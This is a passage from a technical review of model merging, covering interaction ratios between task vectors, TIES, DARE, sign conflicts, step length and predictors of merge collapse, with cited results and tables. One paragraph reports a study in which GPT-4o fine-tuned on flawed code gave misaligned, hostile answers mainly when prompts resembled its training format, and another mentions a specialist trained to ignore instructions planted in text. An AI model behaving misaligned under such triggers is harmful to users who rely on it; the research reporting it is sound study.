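On code and instruction prompts, every interval excludes zero, and the difference was positive for all three seeds in every row. The difference therefore doesn't depend on LoRA or on one model family. For the 7-billion-weight model, the interval on maths prompts also excludes zero, so the lack of a difference on those prompts may be limited to smaller models.

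The growth in the gap between the two merges from 1.5 to 7 billion weights is surprising, because larger models usually merge better. He et al. found that the best merges of pre-trained models recovered about 80% of the specialists' performance at 2 to 3 billion weights and over 90% at 8 to 9 billion. They suggest that tasks compete for limited capacity in small models. If that competition showed up as interaction, we would expect the gap to shrink as models grew. But the gap doesn't measure total interaction, so the two findings don't strictly conflict.

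### Predicting which pairs will interact

Zhu and colleagues also tried to predict interactions involving specialists they had not yet trained, one for summarising documents and one for translating English to French. Based on the earlier results, they predicted that R would be high when either new task was paired with safety or instructions, medium with code, and low with maths. This gave four high pairs and two low pairs, and so eight comparisons between a high pair and a low one.

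Averaged over six kinds of prompt, the high pair had a higher ratio than the low pair in all eight comparisons. The ratios ranged from 9.4% to 16.6% for the high pairs and were 6.1% and 8.5% for the low pairs. The finer prediction, that high pairs would have higher ratios than middling ones, held in only five of eight comparisons.

The score of eight out of eight is weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be, because the comparisons reuse the same specialists. To see how easily chance could produce this score, Zhu and colleagues considered all 12 ways of assigning the high, middling and low labels to the four original tasks. Only the assignment they had predicted scores eight, so the p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083, the lowest this design could give.

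How often the predictions held also depended on the prompts. All eight held on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, and six held on translation prompts. Only four held on code prompts and three on maths prompts, which is no better than guessing. R can also vary widely between prompt types for the same merge. For safety with translation, it was 38.7% on summarisation prompts and 3.8% on maths prompts, so no single number describes how much that pair interacts.

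### What counts as a large ratio?

Zhu and colleagues measured two reference cases to give the ratio a scale. They first paired the code vectors with random vectors of the same length, which gave an R between 0.1% and 0.5%. This suggests that ratios of several percent don't come merely from disturbing the weights. But a random vector may barely change the output, leaving little effect for the code vector to interact with, so the low ratio is more a check on noise than an example of two skills combining well.

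They also paired code vectors from two training runs that differed only in their random seed. They expected a ratio near zero and got 9.3% on code prompts, higher than the 8.5% for code with safety. This number is hard to interpret because the two vectors partly point the same way, so adding them moves the model much further in the direction they share. If the vectors were identical, the interaction formula would become

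f(θ₀ + 2τ) − 2f(θ₀ + τ) + f(θ₀)

which measures how the output curves along a single vector. In the one-weight model from the section on subtraction, where the output is w² and the base weight is 1, adding a step of 1 gives an output of 4 and adding it twice gives 9. The interaction is 9 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 2, although only one skill is involved.

The 9.3% therefore reflects both the effect of combining related tasks and that of taking a longer step. Zhu and colleagues treat it only as an upper reference point. They also note that R is higher when the two tasks are more related. It is lowest for random vectors, and increases in order for code with maths, code with safety, and code with code. This pattern is only suggestive, because they had no separate measure showing that code is more closely related to safety than to maths.

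### The same prompts in three formats

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed only the format of the prompts. They presented 60 problems from two public coding benchmarks as plain text, in the Alpaca template and in ChatML. The Alpaca template, which all the specialists' training examples used, is standard text that introduces an instruction and marks where the response begins. ChatML is Qwen2.5's own chat format and didn't appear in the specialists' training.

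| Format | R for code + safety minus R for code + maths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | +6.9 points | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Alpaca template | +0.3 points | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| ChatML | +12.5 points | 7.7 to 20.9 |

The training template reduced the difference twenty-fold. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that ChatML would also remove it, but the difference was larger in ChatML than in plain text. A chat format alone is therefore not enough to produce the drop.

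The ratio drops because its denominator, the merged model's movement from the base, grows. A follow-up paper, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), found that the Alpaca template increased this movement about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction did not shrink. An interaction of 0.002, for example, would be 8% of the smaller movement but only 0.6% of the larger one. In a small Llama model, the template only about halved the ratio.

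*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also found that a fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on the prompt's format. It reported that chat models stay safer if developers leave the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and add it only when people use the model.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and computer code with hidden security flaws. Even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, 25% were misaligned. This at first seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' experiment, in which the training format made a problem seem to disappear.

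Both results may arise because a familiar format brings out what the model learned in fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues measured that learned behaviour directly, so their number went up, whereas the interaction ratio went down because it has the learned behaviour in its denominator.

### What this means for benchmark tests

A merged model can get a clean result on a benchmark written in the specialists' training format, even though the interaction is just as large as on plain prompts. When the model then continues a plain code file, its output may not be what users would expect from the separate specialists. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing on the kinds of plain prompts that users will send, and comparing the merge with a control merge that shares one of its specialists.

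A low ratio in the template is informative, even though the template has been described as hiding the interference. It means that the specialists' learned changes dominate the output there and the interaction is small by comparison. This may be the more relevant result for a product that always uses that template.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the interaction in ordinary benchmark scores. The four models wrote solutions to 164 problems from HumanEval+ and 378 from MBPP+, two sets of programming exercises with automatic tests. They applied the four-model formula to the share of problems each model solved on its first attempt, then compared the size of the interaction in the two merges. On HumanEval+, the interaction was 4.1 points larger for code with safety (interval −2.4 to 12.6), and on MBPP+ it was 0.15 points smaller (interval −2.7 to 2.4).

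They conclude that such benchmarks can't detect the interaction. The HumanEval+ result is too imprecise to support that conclusion, because it is compatible with both no difference and a large one. The MBPP+ result is more precise and allows only a small difference. This could mean that the benchmark missed something important, or that the interaction in the logits had little effect on whether the code worked.

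### One token, three seeds and plain addition

The main measurements cover only the first token of each answer. For a coding problem, that token may determine whether the answer begins with code or an explanation, which has little to do with programming skill. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured the interaction at every token of fixed reference answers. The difference between the merges fell to 3.7 points on public code prompts and rose to 1.9 on public maths prompts, and both intervals excluded zero. Measuring only the first token therefore partly explains the lack of a difference on maths prompts. Zhu and colleagues also found that the interaction was largest at the first token and 5 to 35 times smaller by the end of a 48-token continuation, so first-token measurements probably overstate how much a whole answer changes.

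Three seeds are also too few to show how much the results vary between training runs. On code prompts in the main experiment, the difference in R was 4.3, 6.1 and 7.5 points for the three seeds. Even if the direction of the difference were random, all three would be positive one time in eight. The intervals account for both seeds and prompts, but resampling three training runs can't show how a fourth would turn out. The repeated results across model sizes and families are therefore stronger evidence than any single interval.

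A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a bad merge, because the divergence measures only the size of the departure from the prediction. In the two-token example, a merged model that answered "yes" 97% of the time would also depart from the predicted 90%, but that interaction would be helpful if "yes" were the right answer.

The method also works only for plain addition. When Zhu and colleagues combined the same vectors with TIES, the combined change was only 40% to 70% as large as with addition. The additive prediction was therefore too large, and the apparent interaction rose by a factor of 1.4 to 7. Much of that rise comes from comparing TIES with a prediction made for addition, so the higher ratio does not show that resolving sign conflicts makes interaction worse.

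## Do opposite signs in the weights cause interference?

Sign conflicts are common when fine-tuned models are merged, but the evidence does not show that they are the main reason merges fail. The signs of large weight changes matter, because reversing them ruins a task vector. But methods that resolve sign conflicts also move the merged model further from its base, which seems to explain much of their advantage.

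### How TIES resolves sign conflicts

Yadav and colleagues argue in the TIES paper that dilution and sign conflict both make important weight changes too small when specialists are averaged. TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", tries to preserve the size of the important changes in three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
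2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes from all the task vectors. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. Merge: for each weight, average only the changes that have the elected sign, leaving out the zeros.

The method then multiplies the result by a scaling coefficient and adds it to the base model.

Suppose three specialists change the same weight by +0.6, −0.5 and +0.1. The plain mean is 0.07, about a ninth of the largest change. If +0.1 is not among the largest 20% of the third specialist's changes, TIES sets it to zero. The other two changes add up to +0.1, so the elected sign is positive. Only +0.6 has that sign, so TIES changes the weight by 0.6. Without trimming, it would change the weight by 0.35, the average of 0.6 and 0.1.

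Sign election in TIES leaves the weight 1.1 away from the second specialist's value, compared with 0.57 for plain averaging. If both tasks depend on this weight, no single value suits both, and election just moves it towards one task's value. TIES helps overall only if the second task can be done well without its change to this weight. In a linear model, this kind of harm to the second task is a side effect rather than an interaction.

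### What TIES gains over plain addition

Yadav and colleagues tested TIES on T5, on CLIP and on T0, a language model with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned T0 with (IA)³, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns numbers that multiply its activations. The table gives average scores, with the coefficients for task arithmetic and TIES chosen on held-out data.

| Model | Tasks | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | Joint training |
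|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 with (IA)³ | 11 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 66.4 | 73.1 |
| T5-base | 7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 83.6 |
| T5-large | 7 | 59.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| Smallest CLIP | 8 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 | 88.9 |
| Largest CLIP | 8 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 93.5 |

TIES beat task arithmetic in every row, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Averaging is task arithmetic with a fixed coefficient, so the gap between the two, 4.3 to 13.7 points, comes from step length alone. In every row, this gap is larger than the further gain from TIES.

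Yadav and colleagues also compared the methods without held-out data for tuning the coefficient. They fixed it at 1 for TIES and at 0.4 for task arithmetic, the value Ilharco and colleagues had recommended. TIES scored 0.9 points higher on T5-large, 2.7 higher on the largest CLIP model and 12.0 higher on the smallest. Most of the 12-point gap came from task arithmetic's poor coefficient, since tuning it raised that method's score from 60.4 to 70.1.

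On T5-base, TIES without tuning scored 69.7, lower than task arithmetic with a fixed coefficient. The paper's main results list task arithmetic at 73.2, but its task-by-task results list 73.9, and averaging the individual task scores confirms the higher figure. Task arithmetic with a fixed coefficient therefore did as well on this model as TIES did after tuning.

A fixed coefficient generally suits TIES better because TIES takes an average, whereas the sum in task arithmetic grows with the number of vectors. On T5-large, the best coefficient for task arithmetic fell from about 1 with two tasks to 0.5 with seven. For TIES it was 1.7 with seven tasks, similar to its usual value with two. TIES was also easier to tune in another test on T5, where its accuracy ranged from 68% to 75% across the coefficients tried, compared with 55% to 75% for task arithmetic.

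Yadav and colleagues then removed one part of TIES at a time and measured performance on held-out data.

| Version of TIES | T5-base | T0 with (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| No trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| No sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Zeros included in the average | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Coefficient fixed at 1 | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Removing sign election lowered the score by 1.4 points on T5-base and 1.1 on T0. The two parts that helped most, tuning the coefficient and leaving zeros out of the average, both affect the size of the step.

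### Flipped signs and borrowed signs

The evidence that signs matter comes mainly from two experiments with the T0 specialists. In the first, Yadav and colleagues altered one task vector at a time. Keeping only the largest 20% of its changes preserved nearly all of the specialist's performance. When they reversed the signs of the largest 20% or 30% of changes, each with some probability, performance fell steadily as that probability rose. Doing the same to the remaining 80% or 70% had little effect.

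This shows that the direction of the large changes matters in a single specialist. But the test doesn't separate the effect of sign from that of size, because reversing a change of 0.6 moves the weight by 1.2, while reversing a change of 0.01 moves it by only 0.02. Reversing all the large changes is also close to negation, which should weaken the skill. Merging is usually milder, because changes such as +0.6 and −0.5 nearly cancel, which is more like deleting a change than reversing it.

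In the second experiment, Yadav and colleagues trained one model on all eleven tasks together and recorded whether training had raised or lowered each weight. They then merged the specialists using these signs instead of the elected ones, but still took the sizes of the changes from the specialists. The merged model's score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, compared with 73.1 for the jointly trained model and 71.4 for the specialists.

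This is a large gain from very little information per weight, but that information comes from a model already trained jointly on the tasks. Each sign shows whether a good joint solution raises or lowers that weight relative to the base model. The borrowed signs also affect weights on which the specialists agree. If every specialist raises a weight and the jointly trained model lowers it, the merge leaves that weight at its base value. Using the borrowed signs only where specialists disagree would show how much of the gain comes from resolving conflicts, but the paper reports no such test.

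Signs from weaker joint models recovered only a little of the benefit. Yadav and colleagues trained two joint models on only 32 examples per task, one from scratch and one starting from the average of the specialists. Merging with the signs from these models gave scores of 66.5 and 67.7, respectively. The experiment shows that good signs are valuable, but ordinary sign election does not necessarily find them.

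### What a sign conflict measures

Sign conflicts also occur between specialists for the same task. Yadav and colleagues examined ten public fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older Google language model, for each of three tasks. Conflicts were about as common among copies trained on the same task as among models trained on different tasks. They suspect that many sets of weights in a network could learn the same task, so separate training runs can change the same weight in opposite directions.

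Merging the ten copies trained on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, gave 59.9% with averaging, 71.8% with task arithmetic and 72.2% with TIES. Task arithmetic lengthens the step without resolving any conflicts, so the longer step produced nearly all of the improvement over averaging.

Chance alone produces many sign conflicts. If n specialists each change a weight in a random direction, the probability that at least two disagree is 1 − 2^(1−n), which is 50% for two specialists and 99.8% for ten. The TIES paper, by Yadav and colleagues, shows that conflicts become more common and performance falls as more models join a merge, but performance would fall even if the conflicts were harmless. The paper does not report a strong correlation between sign conflict and worse performance, although Song and Zheng credit it with showing one. They call sign conflict perhaps the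 most pernicious form of interference in the weights.

The number of sign conflicts can depend on the coordinates we use for the weights. An attention head multiplies two of its matrices together, so we can rotate one and undo the rotation in the other without changing any output. If we apply the same rotation to the base model and all its specialists, plain addition still gives an equivalent merged model. TIES generally gives a different one, because the rotation alters which weight changes are large and which signs disagree.

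### DARE and redundant changes

TIES treats small changes as noise. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) found that keeping even a random selection of changes can preserve a specialist's abilities. Its method, DARE (drop and rescale), sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, a change of 0.002 has a one in ten chance of becoming 0.02 and otherwise becomes zero, so its expected value is still 0.002.

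Each output of a layer adds up contributions from thousands of weights, so the random errors tend to cancel. If the changes to the weights contribute c₁, c₂ and so on to an output, DARE leaves their expected total the same and adds random variation with variance

(p / (1 − p)) · (c₁² + c₂² + …)

The factor in front is 9 when p is 0.9 and 99 when p is 0.99. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models usually still worked well after losing 90% of their changes. A maths model with 70 billion weights still worked well after losing 99% of its changes, but versions with 7 and 13 billion weights did not.

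In most of Yu and colleagues' tests, keeping the largest changes worked worse than keeping random ones, especially at high drop rates, which suggests that the small changes are not just noise. When they kept only the largest 30% of changes, enlarging those changes cut a 7-billion-weight model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 46.70% to 0.37%. The largest changes already make up most of a task vector's length, so enlarging them makes the total change too big. The changes therefore seem to be "redundant" in the sense that their effect is spread across many of them, so a random sample can replace the full set.

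This redundancy has limits. Yu and colleagues took a coding model fine-tuned from Code Llama and calculated its task vector from Llama 2, which Meta had trained further to make Code Llama. The vector therefore included the changes from 500 billion tokens of extra training, and many of its changes were larger than 0.01. Dropping 10% of the vector's changes cut the model's score on a coding test from 63.41% to zero. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) traces such failures to large rescaling factors and to weight changes with a high mean and variance. A smaller rescaling factor can reduce the damage.

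*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) disputes Yu and colleagues' explanation of why DARE works. It argues that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary. The edit must instead have a random effect on the product of each weight's change and the gradient of the loss, which approximates how much that change affects the loss. The paper tested this by scaling positive and negative changes differently, then doing the same with positive and negative products. On this account, the sign of a change doesn't show whether the change helps or hurts unless the gradient is also known.

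### Does dropping changes prevent interference?

Yu and colleagues hoped that DARE would also reduce interference, since two vectors with few remaining changes rarely alter the same weight, but the results were mixed. When they merged models fine-tuned for following instructions, maths and coding, each with 13 billion weights, adding DARE to task arithmetic raised one coding score from 18.29% to 23.17% but lowered the GSM8K score from 58.45% to 56.48%. On smaller models such as BERT, DARE changed the average score by between −0.03% and +0.84%, depending on the merging method.

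TIES did not reliably help either. When Yu and colleagues merged only the instruction and maths specialists, task arithmetic scored 66.34% on GSM8K and TIES scored 15.77%. Adding DARE to TIES raised its score to 36.16%.

DARE also allows a direct test of whether conflicts at individual weights cause merges to fail. Suppose two specialists change a weight by +0.6 and −0.5, and p is 0.9. DARE has four possible results:

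| Changes that remain | Probability | Total change to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 |
| Only the first | 9% | +6 |
| Only the second | 9% | −5 |
| Both | 1% | +1 |

The expected change is still +0.1, as in plain addition, but the two changes now overlap only one time in a hundred. If such overlaps were ruining a merge, DARE should repair it.

Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, tried this on Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions about short texts. They trained four specialists, one each to cope with misleading option names, sort requests to a personnel department, ignore instructions planted in the text, and handle long texts full of irrelevant words. They used a version of Laya with ordinary fine-tuning as the base model and calculated the task vectors relative to it. For each merge, they measured general accuracy and the average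 share of the specialists' gains that the merged model kept.

Adding all four vectors with a coefficient of 1 kept 42% of the gains and lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points. DARE with p at 0.9 leaves only about 5% of weights with changes from more than one specialist, but the merge still lowered general accuracy by 9.5 points and kept 38% of the gains. The random variation that DARE adds could have hidden some benefit from the reduced overlap, although DARE did almost no harm at a coefficient of 0.25.

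When Khan and colleagues dropped 90% of the weight changes without enlarging the rest, general accuracy no longer fell, but the merged model kept only 22% of the gains. Dropping changes therefore prevented the loss of general accuracy only when it also made the total change to the weights much smaller.

### Signs or step length?

Khan and colleagues also tested trimming and sign election separately, which lets us compare the effects of signs and step length. The next table lists their merges by how many of the base model's decisions each one changed on 1,065 general test questions, a rough measure of how far the merge moved the model's behaviour.

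| Merge | Decisions changed | Gains kept | General accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming only | 5.2% | 31% | +0.5 |
| TIES, coefficient 0.5 | 5.5% | 36% | +1.1 |
| Plain addition, 0.25 | 8.8% | 52% | +1.7 |
| Sign election only | 10.4% | 59% | +1.9 |
| TIES, 1.0 | 11.0% | 64% | +1.5 |
| Plain addition, 0.5 | 13.4% | 75% | +1.1 |
| TIES, 1.5 | 13.4% | 76% | +1.1 |
| Plain addition, 1.0 | 24.1% | 42% | −9.0 |

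In every row but the last, merges that changed more decisions kept more of the gains, whichever method produced them. Linear interpolation between plain addition at 0.25 and 0.5 predicts, from the number of decisions each method changed, that sign election would keep 60% of the gains and TIES at 1.0 would keep 63%. They actually kept 59% and 64%. At their best coefficients, plain addition and TIES performed practically the same. Sign election beat plain averaging, but by no more than we would expect from its longer step.

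This is the clearest evidence that step length matters more than sign conflict, but it comes from one small model. Khan and colleagues chose the best coefficients on the test questions, and the shares of gains kept have intervals of about 12 points either way. There was also less conflict than usual, because the specialists shared most of their training data. When two specialists had both changed a weight by a large amount, the signs agreed 88% of the time. Sign election could matter more for tasks that have less in common. Still, resolving conflicts left most of the gap to joint training open. Joint training kept 116% and 120% of the gains in two runs, which is possible because the joint model learned from all the specialists' data.

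The signs also contained little information beyond the angle between the vectors. For two random vectors with cosine similarity c, the expected share of weights with matching signs is

½ + arcsin(c)/π

This formula predicted 65.0% sign agreement on average between Khan and colleagues' specialists, and the measured figure was 66.5%. It also fits McClendon's two specialists, whose weight changes had the same sign 51.9% of the time. The formula gives this figure for a cosine of 0.06, which is at the low end of the range McClendon measured.

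Most of the disagreement may come from chance in training rather than from the tasks. Khan and colleagues trained the specialist for misleading names three times and compared each version with a differently seeded base model. The resulting vectors had a cosine of only 0.04. From this they estimate that about 3% of a specialist vector's squared length reflects what it was trained to do, and the rest is variation between training runs. Two specialists can therefore disagree about most weights even if their tasks are compatible.

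Cancellation is useful when it removes such noise. Hitit and colleagues found that TIES barely improved public language models, and they suggest that averaging was more stable for this reason. Averaging lets unrelated changes cancel, which keeps the merged model close to its base. TIES trims away the small changes that would have helped with this, and its sign election prevents many of the large ones from cancelling. As they raised the coefficient for TIES, the merged vector quickly grew longer and accuracy fell. The longer vector that TIES produces can therefore help when the plain average is too short, but it can hurt when it moves the model too far from its base.

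### Later versions of the sign account

In their 2024 study of PaLM-2, Yadav and colleagues repeat that noisy changes and conflicting signs both hurt merging. Yet TIES did no better than simple averaging on their largest instruction-tuned model. Both could be true if larger models are less sensitive to conflicts, but the study provides no evidence that resolving them still helps at that scale.

*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found fewer sign conflicts between specialists trained by reinforcement learning than between specialists trained on worked examples, especially among the largest weight changes. It interprets this as evidence that the specialists trained by reinforcement learning interfere less with each other. But the evidence is a correlation, and reinforcement learning may make models easier to merge for other reasons.

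*Sparsity Curse* (2026) accepts that conflicts need resolving but reports that voting on signs works poorly for specialists trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. When two specialists' changes to a weight agree, its method adds them together. When they conflict, it keeps the change from the specialist whose task is more sensitive to that weight. This addresses a weakness of TIES, which judges a change's importance by its size and ignores its effect on the output.

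The best support for the sign account comes from *EMR-Merging* (2024), which builds one shared vector by election. For each task, it then masks out the shared changes whose signs oppose that task's own and rescales what remains. On eight specialists made from the smallest CLIP model, election alone performed badly. Adding the masks improved performance by 27.5%, rescaling by 12.6%, and both together by 29.4%, so removing changes with opposing signs helped more than correcting the size of the step.

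However, each mask contains information about one specialist's solution, much as the borrowed signs did about the joint solution. The mask also removes many changes made for other tasks at weights that the current task changed very little, so it reduces side effects in general. Because every task has its own mask, the method produces a set of related models rather than one merged model, and the user has to know which task an input belongs to. Crisostomi cites evidence that merging hides information about individual tasks instead of destroying it, which would explain why masks can recover so much.

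*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the count of conflicts with a Coherence Ratio, which also accounts for the size of the changes. For each weight, it in effect divides the square of the average change by the average of the squared changes. The ratio is 1 when all the specialists make the same change and 0 when their changes cancel completely. Changes of +0.6, −0.5 and +0.1 give a ratio of about 0.02. If the second change were +0.5, the ratio would be about 0.77.

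This is a better description of disagreement, but it still uses only the weights. Identical task vectors count as having no interference, even if the change they share does serious harm. Such a measure can show that specialists disagree, but not that the disagreement affects any output. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found little correlation between conflicts in the weights and merge collapse.

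## What predicts that a merge will fail?

The size of the specialists' weight changes is the best predictor so far of whether a merge will damage the base model. The distance between the specialists' hidden states, the numbers a network computes between its layers, helps predict which tasks will lose the most performance compared with their specialists. Disagreement between the weight changes predicts little. Interaction can be large in a failed merge, but removing it has not reliably repaired the merge.

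### Fragile tasks

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and T5 families separately on each of eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. For each model, they merged the eight resulting specialists by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP, which follows an arc between models instead of a straight line. They also merged 25 random groups of eight public LoRA specialists. They measured loss as the percentage of a specialist's score that the merged model loses on that specialist's task.

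The average loss on GLUE ranged from 13% to 66%, depending on the model and method. In about two-thirds of the random groups, the worst-hit task lost more than 30%. The losses were very uneven, as these accuracies for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights show.

| Test | Specialist | Averaging | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 89.9% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 47.7% |
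| QQP (duplicate questions) | 88.0% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 78.9% | 19.7% | 16.9% | 43.7% |

Cao and colleagues found that the losses on GLUE varied significantly between tasks (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶) but not between methods (p = 0.58). They found the same pattern in the public specialists.

The method can still matter a lot. On the Llama model with 8 billion weights, DARE lost 66% on average and plain averaging lost 22%. Three of the five methods, plain averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP, build almost the same model, because this version of task arithmetic divides the sum by the number of specialists and SLERP ends up close to the average. Every GLUE merge contained all eight specialists, so the test shows that some tasks are fragile, but not that particular combinations of tasks are incompatible.

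Some of the scores suggest trouble with answering rather than lost knowledge. All four tests in the table offer two choices, so a 0% score on sentiment probably means that the model gave no valid answers. On QQP, all five methods scored exactly 63.2%, as they would if every merged model gave the same answer to every question.

### Hidden states compared with weight conflicts

To compare predictors, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of GLUE specialists fine-tuned from the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. They calculated several measures of conflict between each pair's weights. They also ran both specialists on five examples from every task and measured the distance between their last-layer hidden states. They rescaled these distances into a similarity score, from 0 for the most distant pair to 1 for the closest. The table gives the p-value for each measure's correlation with the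 loss (below 0.05 counts as significant).

| Measure | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight differences | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.834 | 0.085 |
| Share of opposite signs | 0.460 | 0.659 | 0.379 | 0.882 | 0.408 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.459 | 0.296 | 0.262 | 0.635 | 0.444 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.145 | 0.001 |

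The paper doesn't report the correlations, but we can estimate them from the p-values. If the 28 pairs were independent, a p-value of 0.001 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.59, which would explain about a third of the variation in loss. The best weight measure, with a p-value of 0.085, would explain about a tenth. But the pairs aren't independent, because each specialist appears in seven of them. The WNLI specialist was by far the least similar to the others, and WNLI lost the most in the eight-way merge, so this one task could account for much of the correlation.

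For larger merges, Cao and colleagues give each task a difficulty score, which is 1 divided by its average similarity to the other tasks. WNLI scored 4.9, QQP 2.5, and the other GLUE tasks between 1.5 and 1.8. The score is better for finding outliers than for ranking the remaining tasks. In one group of public specialists, the task with the highest score, 8.2, lost 76% of its performance under averaging. But tasks with scores of 1.6 and 1.9 lost 30% and 40%, while a task with a score of 2.2 improved by 2.5%. In another group, replacing the outlier with more compatible tasks cut the largest loss under TIES from 71% to between 18% and 19%.

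The distance between two specialists' hidden states can't measure how their task vectors interact, because neither specialist contains both vectors. It reflects what each vector does alone, including how it changes the hidden states for the other task's inputs.

It may also reflect dilution. Averaging eight task vectors applies only an eighth of each one, so a specialist that moved far from the base model could lose most of its skill even if no other vector interfered. Such a specialist would probably also be far from the others. Cao and colleagues give no scores for the base models and don't test larger coefficients, so we can't tell from their results whether another vector damaged a skill or the merge barely added it.

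### A floor that is usually a ceiling

Cao and colleagues also offer a mathematical limit on merging. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two specialists' hidden states, and d the number of values in a hidden state. The distortion of a merge is the squared distance from its hidden state to that of the furthest specialist, averaged over inputs. Their introduction states that no weighted average of the specialists can have a distortion below

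Δ² · d / (2(d + 1))

In the theorem, this expression is instead an upper limit on the distortion of the best merge, and the lower limit for any merge is Δ²/4.

The expression above comes from Jung's theorem, a 1901 result about the smallest ball that encloses a set of points. If no two points are more than Δ apart, the squared radius of that ball is at most this expression. The centre of the ball is the best place for a merged model, because it minimises the distance to the furthest specialist. If every pair of n specialists is exactly Δ apart, the squared radius is Δ²(n − 1)/(2n).

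| Specialists, all Δ apart | Smallest possible distortion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 Δ² |
| 3 | 0.33 Δ² |
| 8 | 0.44 Δ² |
| d + 1 | Δ² · d / (2(d + 1)) |

For a single input, the expression is a lower bound on the distortion only if the specialists include d + 1 that are all Δ apart, which would take 2,001 specialists in a layer 2,000 values wide. At that width the expression is almost 0.5 Δ², but the best point for two specialists is halfway between them, where the distortion is half that. For eight specialists, the lowest achievable distortion is at most 0.44 Δ², because eight points span at most seven dimensions.

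Even the correct limits are little help in predicting failed merges. The proof assumes that every weighted average of the specialists has a low training loss, which comes close to assuming that merging works. It then concludes that hidden states mix in the same proportions as weights, but low loss doesn't guarantee this, and the step excludes any interaction between the specialists. The theorem also measures distance between hidden states rather than performance, and a hidden state can move a long way without changing the model's answer.

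### A warning from the variance

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* tries to predict failure from the weights alone, before anyone builds the merged model. Suppose K specialists change a weight by τ₁, …, τ_K, with mean m. Expanding the square gives

(1/K) Σ(τₖ − m)² = (1/K) Στₖ² − m²

The left side is the variance of the changes, and the right side is their mean square minus the square of their mean. The variance is therefore the squared size that averaging removes. For changes of +0.6 and −0.5, the mean is 0.05 and the mean square is 0.305, so the variance is 0.305 − 0.0025 = 0.3025, and averaging removes almost all of the change. Changes of +0.6 and +0.5 have the same mean square, but their variance is only 0.0025.

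Lee and colleagues turn this identity into a warning score by treating each specialist's change as a shared signal plus independent noise with variance v. Averaging K specialists reduces the noise variance to v/K. Multiplying the average by a merge coefficient c then gives noise with a standard deviation of c√(v/K). They replace the unknown v with I, the measured variance averaged over the weights:

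score = c√(I/K)

Treating everything the specialists don't share as noise is a strong assumption, because a useful skill that only one of them has also adds to the variance.

Their usual merge makes only small changes to the base model. It multiplies the average of the task vectors, rather than their sum, by a coefficient c. By default c is 1/K, where K is the number of specialists, so a merge of two applies only a quarter of each task vector. They also shrink all the vectors to the length of the shortest and change only the MLP layers, leaving attention unchanged.

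Lee and colleagues evaluated 22 merges of two to eight specialists from four model families. They call a merge destructive if its average on six benchmarks falls more than 10 points below the base model's, or if its perplexity exceeds 100. Seven merges were destructive, and the other fifteen fell at most about a point below the base model. The score exceeded a threshold of 0.0019 for five of the seven destructive merges and for none of the others.

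They set the threshold using the first nine merges, then predicted the outcomes of fourteen more before testing them. Twelve predictions were correct, compared with nine if they had always predicted "harmless". The improvement came from identifying three of the five failures without any false alarms.

All seven failures involved Qwen2.5 models, and four of the five that the score predicted included a Qwen2.5 code specialist. None of 28 other public pairs without a code specialist reached even half the threshold. For public models, then, the score may mostly detect one kind of specialist that was trained unusually heavily.

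The most informative test used two specialists that Lee and colleagues trained themselves, one on Japanese web pages and one on biomedical abstracts. After each had trained on a billion tokens, the score was 0.0007 and the merge was harmless. After another billion tokens each at five times the learning rate, the score reached 0.0052 and the merged model fell 20.3 points below the base model, as they had predicted, even though both specialists had improved in their own domains. Both merges involved the same tasks, so the choice of tasks alone can't explain why only the later one failed.

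### Size predicts better than disagreement

Lee and colleagues also compared their score with simpler measures on the same 22 merges. For each measure, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless merge. A measure with no predictive value would get 0.5.

| Measure | Probability |
|---|---|
| Variance score | 0.98 |
| Total size of the changes | 1.00 |
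| Size of the average change | 1.00 |
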